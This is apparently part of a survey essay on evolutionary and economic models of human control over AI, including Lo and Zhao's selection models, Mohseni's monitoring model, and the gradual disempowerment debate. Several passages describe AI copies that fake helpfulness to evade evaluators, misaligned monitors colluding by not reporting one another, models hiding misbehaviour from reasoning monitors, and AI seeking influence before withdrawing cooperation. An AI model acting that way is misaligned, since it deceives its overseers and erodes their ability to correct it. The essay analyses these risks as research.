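Finding out which AI systems help people takes time and money, but everyone may benefit from it. Lo and Zhao therefore ask whether people would keep doing it. They imagine two types of people, those who judge AI systems before restoring them and those who restore them at random.

With the figures above and no self-repair, about 71% of people would have to judge perfectly before selection favoured any helping. If only half do, their effort doesn't improve AI behaviour. If 80% do, everyone benefits, including the 20% who made no effort. Lo and Zhao find that judging dies out when people who judge and people who don't benefit from it equally. It can survive if those who judge keep some of the benefit, but usually only if enough people are already doing it.

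The model treats judging as an inherited trait that dies out because it leaves people with fewer descendants. This is an odd account of how people choose software, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions may behave differently. A regulator could test each system once and publish the results, which would take far less work than having everyone investigate. But free-riding doesn't require inheritance. An insurer comparing two AI suppliers, for example, has little reason to pay extra for the one that does more for the public.

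### How much helping people would need

Selection may favour a smaller share of helpful AI copies than people need to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies speed up human population growth, that unhelpful ones slow it down, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If an unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, and these effects can grow without limit, at least a third of copies must help for people to survive in the long run, so a favoured share of 20% would be too small.

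Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values to see how often selection favours enough helping for people to survive. The chance of a failure ranged from 0.1% to 5% per cycle, the cost of helping from 2% to 50%, and the share that people need from 0.10 to 0.90. No lineage could repair itself, and people gave no ordinary rewards. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of the combinations and enough in 2.4%.

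Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. They chose the ranges for illustration, and there is no record of past failures from which to estimate how often a whole lineage might fail. The result also depends strongly on the assumptions. The survival condition held in 36.4% of combinations when people added a reward worth 20% of a copy's resources, and in 99.7% when failures were more frequent, judgement was better, helping took fewer resources and people's needs were smaller. But the baseline leaves out self-repair. With self-repair at a tenth of people's capacity, selection favoured no helping at all in 95% of baseline combinations.

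Complete dependence does protect people in another way. If AI systems cannot restore themselves, then as the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to restore them after a failure. The AI population shrinks as a result and does people less harm. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this keeps the human population from falling to zero, even when selection favours too little helping for that population to grow steadily.

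Once AI can recover and grow without people, the outcome may depend on the chance timing of failures. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when the failures happened. In 52% of them, the human population grew enough within ten human generations that its repair capacity made it worthwhile for AI to give people sufficient help. In one of these runs, five failures in the first generation slowed the growth of AI and gave people time. By contrast, people died out in a run with only one failure.

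### Staying able to do without AI

People can also insure themselves against AI failures by keeping the ability to manage alone. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to this choice. Independence costs people something in ordinary times, because working with AI is more productive, but it saves them when AI fails. The share of people who stay independent under selection is

independent share = chance that AI fails ÷ cost of independence

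with a maximum of 1. Both quantities refer to one human generation of roughly 25 to 30 years. If independence costs people 30% of their growth and AI fails in 15% of generations, half of them stay independent. If engineers make AI more reliable and the chance of failure falls to 3%, only a tenth do.

Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to penalise AI systems is proportional to the share of people who are independent. Suppose a fully independent population could cut an unhelpful lineage's growth by half, and helping people uses a fifth of a lineage's resources. When a tenth of people are independent, the penalty is only 5%, so an unhelpful lineage grows faster than a helpful one. The helpful lineage grows faster only if more than 40% of people stay independent, which requires a failure in more than 12% of generations. More reliable AI can therefore leave people less able to control it,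 without anyone deciding to give up control.

The model rests on a harsh assumption, that people who rely on AI leave no descendants if the AI fails. The suspension of Fable 5 had no such effect, and in most failures people could help one another. But milder failures would give people even less reason to keep their independence. Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose for themselves. The exit plans that European law requires of banks and insurers are a modest example.

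### Partner choice and sanctions

Other species face a similar problem with partners that take without giving. Soybeans and other legumes house root bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. A bacterium that supplied little nitrogen could save its energy for its own growth, but the plant can respond by giving it fewer resources, which biologists call a sanction. In a related process called partner choice, an organism picks a good partner at the start or leaves a bad one.

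Mohseni points out that both require leverage, and he cites biologists' finding that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Lo and Zhao's result about self-repair is an example. People sanction less helpful systems by restoring helpful ones first, and this sanction weakens as the less helpful systems learn to restore themselves.

Mohseni also has his own model of selection, in which variants of an AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Misaligned variants spread if

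chance of detection × fraction of resources lost when caught < share that aligned variants leave to people

If aligned variants leave people a third of the resources and misaligned variants lose half of what they have when caught, monitors must catch more than two-thirds of misaligned variants to stop them spreading. The penalty can come from a monitor, a developer who retires the variant, or customers who stop using it. Detection may become harder as AI systems become more capable, since they may be better at hiding what they do.

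Using AI systems as monitors creates a further risk, because misaligned variants may not report one another. Suppose monitors catch 90% of offenders when all the monitors are aligned, and the rate falls as misaligned variants become more common. With the same shares, misaligned variants die out if they start below about 26% of the population and take over if they start above that level. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

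Heavier sanctions always help in Mohseni's model, but they can backfire in Lo and Zhao's. Suppose evaluators misjudge one copy in ten, and that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, merely appearing helpful by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. If the penalty for unhelpful copies is less than about 12% of their growth, copies that ignore people grow fastest. If it is more than about 56%, copies that merely appear helpful grow fastest, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest copies by mistake but never penalise successful fakes. Genuinely helpful copies grow fastest only when the penalty is between those limits.

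Something like this has happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* also warns against both too little and too much control, but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its simulations, people and AI settle into a stable relationship with almost no domination when governance is moderate. The paper assumes this governance is in place, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether people would keep putting resources into it.

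### Breeding or natural selection?

Most AI systems do not yet spread by themselves. Developers decide which versions to train further, sell or retire, much as farmers decide which animals to breed. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who thinks natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They accept that AI development fits a minimal definition of natural selection, but think it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent people direct it more. They argue that developers can look ahead and select for obedience and docility, so even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish systems.

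Boudry still takes evolution seriously. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and one that works in software as well as in living things. The better-known argument is that a sufficiently intelligent system would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry finds that argument "weak and speculative" by comparison. He disagrees with Hendrycks mainly about how much control people have over the selection.

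In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that developers have less control than they appear to, because competition constrains their choices. He sees little point in calling it artificial selection when a company makes its AI more competitive to avoid losing customers. Anyone who expects natural selection to be weak would have to argue that AI systems adapt slowly, that there are few different ones, and that they compete little. The leading developers are few, but they compete hard and may train new models several times a year.

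The history of GPT-4o partly supports both views. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and later retired the whole model despite protests, much as a breeder can stop breeding from a popular but bad-tempered animal. But users' approval had helped produce that update, and OpenAI could retire the model because it had newer ones to sell.

Breeding protects people only if breeders select for what is good for people. A developer that keeps whichever version brings the most renewals may breed systems that customers find hard to leave, and may do so deliberately. Hendrycks lists making people more dependent among the selfish traits that developers cannot easily remove by changing what a system's training rewards. In Lo and Zhao's terms, a good breeder judges systems accurately and rewards helpfulness enough to outweigh what a system gives up by helping. With such a breeder, selection would favour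 systems that always help, even if shared failures were rare.

If developers lost control of copying, the effects of breeding might still last a long time. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations that people had first selected for helpfulness and then stopped controlling, although they still restored helpful copies more often than others. Selection then favoured only 20%, 38% and 48% helpful behaviour, but on average at least 87% of behaviour remained helpful during the first 50 cycles. The populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to the lower levels, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months a cycle.

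Helpfulness would fade much faster if people stopped distinguishing between systems. Lo and Zhao calculate that a lineage that always helps, and spends 5% of its resources on helping, would then shrink to about 8% of its former size relative to an unhelpful rival within 50 cycles, or about 25 years.

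## How dependence on AI could weaken human control of institutions

People can reward helpful AI systems and retire harmful ones only through the companies, governments and courts that control them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces the human work these institutions need, they could slowly stop responding to people, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

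### Why institutions have served people

The argument begins with the past. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. A factory owner who treated workers badly might lose them to a rival, and a government that angered its soldiers might find nobody willing to defend it. AI could remove this pressure in all three areas:

| | What it has needed from people | What could replace them |
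|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and business decisions | AI workers and managers |
| State | Taxes on wages, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI profits, military robots and automated offices |
| Culture | Writers, artists and an audience | AI-made articles, films and companions, and AI systems that choose what spreads |

Companies and governments would replace people with AI one job at a time, usually because AI was cheaper or better at that job. As they came to need people less, they would lose less by ignoring them.

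The last premise is that institutions may lose the ability to correct one another. Today, when one institution fails people, another can often correct it, as when voters restrain a company through the law or journalists expose a bad minister. But companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for weaker laws and influence what voters read. If all three areas move away from human control at once, none may be able to correct the others. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become permanent, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

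It is uncertain how much the first premise explains, since laws and moral beliefs also make institutions treat people well. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the model but doubts that civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing, so the decline may have begun long before AI. If that is right, being needed never protected people much, because schools and newspapers have needed them all along.

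### A state that lives on AI profits

A government that spends €100 billion a year might raise €70 billion by taxing wages and €30 billion from other sources. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about €35 billion in wage taxes alone, so it has good reason to keep workers content.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Taxes on wages bring in €15 billion, and AI companies pay €70 billion in tax. The government would now lose €7.5 billion from the same strike, but €35 billion if the companies moved half their business abroad. By Emerson's measure, the government depends on the companies about as much as it used to depend on the country's workers.

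This changes which policies pay for themselves. Suppose an extra €1 billion for schools once brought back €1.2 billion in taxes, because better-educated people earned more. Now it brings back only €0.2 billion, while €1 billion spent on power lines for data centres brings back €1.5 billion. Parents can still vote for school funding, but a finance minister who agrees to it now loses the government €800 million, where the same decision used to gain it €200 million.

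The parents may also find it harder to get their way through protest or the news. If the police use robots, ministers no longer have to worry that officers will refuse to break up a march. If AI systems write most of the news and the systems' owners want power lines, parents may hear little about the state of the schools. They could still vote the government out, but the next finance minister would face the same figures.

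Governments may have trouble reaching this position. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the public finances of the 27 EU countries, where governments tax work more heavily than capital. With hypothetical tax rates of 40% on wages and 20% on profits, a government would lose €20 for every €100 of income that moved from wages to profits. Deficits therefore tend to grow as labour's share of income falls, even though output and wages rise in the model's baseline. Governments could come to depend less on people even as people's pay rose.

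A government could tax spending instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Lockwood, who think consumption taxes could fund much of the redistribution while labour's share of income is falling, but may fail once AI does nearly everything. One difficulty is that if people live on a basic income, a tax on their spending only takes back part of what the state paid them.

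*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and should do so soon, before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds. The timing makes sense, but a state that came to rely on token taxes would need its workers less, which is the danger the paper describes. Voters would therefore have to decide who receives the money, and who can change that rule, while the government still needs them.

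### Nobody has to want power

The finance minister in this example only wanted to balance the budget, and the AI systems did what people asked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control over humanity's future as an accumulation of many local, often rational decisions to delegate. Humanity has no central authority that could assess the combined effect of these decisions and object to it.

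A system or company that deliberately keeps people dependent makes leaving difficult because it still needs something they could withhold, such as electricity or subscriptions. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people still depend on institutions that no longer need them. The remedies also differ, because a court could punish an AI company that sabotaged its rivals, but punishing the finance minister would not make schools pay for themselves again.

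An AI company can use a country's dependence on it as leverage even if nobody planned that dependence. For example, it might lobby for power lines and warn that it will leave the country if the government raises its taxes.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the loss of human control mainly to short-sighted politics. It argues that public outrage over the wrong things makes human debate look inefficient, so officials delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to challenge those decisions, although they keep the right to vote. Delegation could have this effect, but the trials with doctors and students give mixed evidence on how much ability people lose, and none of the trials included voters or officials.

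### Warnings from 1909 to 2021

E. M. Forster imagined the end of such a process in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When the music starts to go wrong, people complain to a committee, and after a while they get used to the noise. Then the system that repairs the Machine breaks down too, and nearly everyone dies. The Machine has no ambitions of its own, but people have forgotten how to live without it.

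In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines may develop strategies faster than their programmers can follow. Being able to stop a machine is of little use if people notice the problem too late. Wiener gives the example of a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory do not match what a country wants. Such a machine could win under those rules and still destroy the country. He also recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water and almost drowns before his master comes home.

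Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, thought people would come to depend on machines by accepting more and more of their decisions, because those decisions worked better. In his 1995 manifesto, he wrote that society would eventually be too complicated for people to run, and that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose or machines to seize it in a revolt. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage in Wired in 2000. He condemned the murders but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage also considers a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work, which is closer to what many critics of Kulveit and colleagues expect.

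Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how institutions could go wrong while appearing to succeed. Trial and error is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to reduce reported crime, for example by discouraging complaints, much more easily than it can learn to prevent crime. Investors might own more and more on paper while their advisers gave them only the impression of influence. People would fix some of these problems at first, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for them to make without AI.

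In the second part of Christiano's essay, some AI systems do seek influence. They make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once, and then stop cooperating. He adds that this might happen without any visible catastrophe, when military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. The first part doesn't require systems that seek influence, so it is the closer forerunner of gradual disempowerment. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

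### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from rents, meaning income from owning something scarce such as oil, rather than from taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published a series of essays predicting an "intelligence curse", named after the "resource curse" that leaves ordinary people in many oil states worse off than people in countries with more varied economies. Drago's earlier essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that governments and companies that earn their income from AI would get no return on educating people for jobs, so they would have less reason to pay for it.

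Oil states vary far more than *Position* suggests. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and services. But Saudi citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so the country is still a warning that a government that doesn't need its people may keep them comfortable while giving them no say.

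Norway is the usual example of an oil state that escaped the resource curse. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it kept taxing wages, so its government continued to depend on its workers. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, another country in the comparison, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions protected Norway. That criticism is fair, and it applies to anyone who cites Norway as a reason for either alarm or hope.

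*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) is more hopeful about public funds like those of Singapore and Abu Dhabi, which show that a capable state can turn concentrated income into public assets. It recommends starting early to build the means to tax or own AI income. This may be harder with AI than with oil, because an oil field cannot move abroad. A country with no AI companies may have nothing to tax. Abu Dhabi also has the same weakness as Saudi Arabia, since its people benefit from the fund without controlling it.

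The comparison may also overstate the link between taxes and political influence. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the wider danger seriously but doubts that this link is crucial. Pensioners, for instance, pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in democracies work hard to please them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want good pensions themselves. No country has yet tested whether votes give people as much influence when the economy needs hardly anyone's labour.

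### Would votes and shares be enough?

It is not obvious how people would lose control while they still own the companies and elect the governments. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He finds the concept useful for thinking about those dangers but does not consider it an important separate danger. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI.

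Shares protect only people who have them, and ordinary savers often cannot buy into private companies during their fastest growth. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if she loses her shares. Davidson replies that property already depends completely on the state, and that people could have AI systems invest for them. This is a good answer for people with capital but does little for those who have only their labour to sell, so it supports his prediction that power would become concentrated.

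People might also lose some influence without losing all of it. One passage by Christiano that came up in the same discussion imagines AI systems with goals of their own that hold 1% of the world's resources and devote everything to influencing the distant future. People hold the other 99% but devote only a tenth of it to that purpose:

AI systems' share of influence = 1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

Christiano regards this as a one-time loss. People would keep the other 91% as long as they managed their resources as well as the AI systems did. Otherwise, their share could keep shrinking.

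Defenders of the argument compare voters to the British monarch. Officials in the United Kingdom still collect taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics point out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, which had him beheaded in 1649, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. This history suggests that people would notice they were losing power and resist. But Charles lost because Parliament had the stronger army. If voters are in the King's position, their resistance is more likely to succeed while soldiers and police are still human.

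### Warnings from aligned AI

Many critics expect aligned AI to prevent the problem. A voter could ask her assistant whether her country was heading for trouble and what she could do about it. Companies and governments could also let people appoint AI representatives to look after their interests. A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem.

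How much control people keep depends largely on whom the AI serves. The finance ministry's system could be perfectly aligned with the ministry and truthfully advise it that power lines raise more money than schools. A parent's assistant could tell her what the ministry was planning, but she would still have to find a way to stop it. If the reform she needed threatened the government, a system under government supervision might refuse to help her. Davidson asks why ministers would not notice that their own systems were pushing them aside and change the systems' goals. Ministers probably would do so, but that would protect them and not necessarily anyone else.

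People may also prefer not to hear advice about distant problems. If an assistant respects that wish, a person can end up badly off even though the assistant never disobeyed her. Developers could build assistants that press people to reflect, but then the developers would be deciding which of people's wishes count. Good advice would still make this danger much smaller, because a few people who listened to it could warn the rest, as journalists and scientists do now.

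### Competition and resistance

Competition among institutions could protect people if the institutions compete for something people have, as broadcasters compete for viewers and parties for votes. This might work even when AI makes nearly all culture. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, they might still hold people's attention, because a little money could buy content about as engaging as anyone else's.

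But competition also drives the replacement of people, so it weakens them as workers even as it helps them as customers and voters. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses military robots may fear its neighbours. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that stopping people from using the better system would take unprecedented coordination, and tighter restrictions than stopping anyone from building it.

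In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Both describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible. People react to what they believe is coming, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists.

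In the invented country, this might mean a general strike in the early years, when one would still cost the government €35 billion. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would always succeed, and he thinks events might change direction several times. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but people could still react too late, or fight one another over AI and lose control sooner.

### Attempts to measure the process

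Nobody has yet measured how far institutions depend on people in a way that would settle these disputes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture, which averages four scores between 0 and 1:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

Production is the share of popular works made mainly by people, and selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people make. Participation measures how much people deal with one another rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. The weights *w* add up to 1. A country with scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 gets an index of 0.50 if the weights are equal. But each country would set its own weights, and this one could raise its index to 0.68 by giving participation a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. That would hide its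 low selection score of 0.2, which means that AI makes 80% of the decisions about what to distribute.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved without the adviser − what she can now expect to achieve

The measure subtracts what she can now expect to achieve from what she could have achieved alone, judging both by her original goals. If she could have achieved 60 alone and can now expect 50, the result is 10. In the model, she can secure less by her own choices as the adviser's influence over her grows, but her goals stay the same. The paper leaves out advice that changes what she wants. The measure can also miss dependence. If she could have achieved 60 alone and now achieves 70 with the adviser, the result is −10, which looks like a benefit, even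 if she would achieve only 40 without the adviser now and so would lose 30 by stopping.

*Who's in Charge?* measured something similar in real conversations, but adding up individual cases does not show what is happening to institutions. The paper suggests that individual cases could affect institutions through competition. Teams of people and AI may produce work that reflects human values less well than people's own work does. If those teams are also more efficient, they will win business from people who work without AI, and more of the economy will come to reflect human values less well.

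Sienicki and Sienicki would assess people's present influence separately from the chance that they lose it for good. In the country that lives on AI taxes, people could have little influence and still regain it, provided parliament can change the tax laws and the police will enforce them. Governments already publish how much of their revenue comes from wages, so a fall in that share would be easy to track. It is harder to find out whether the police would obey parliament, and a country might learn this only in a crisis.
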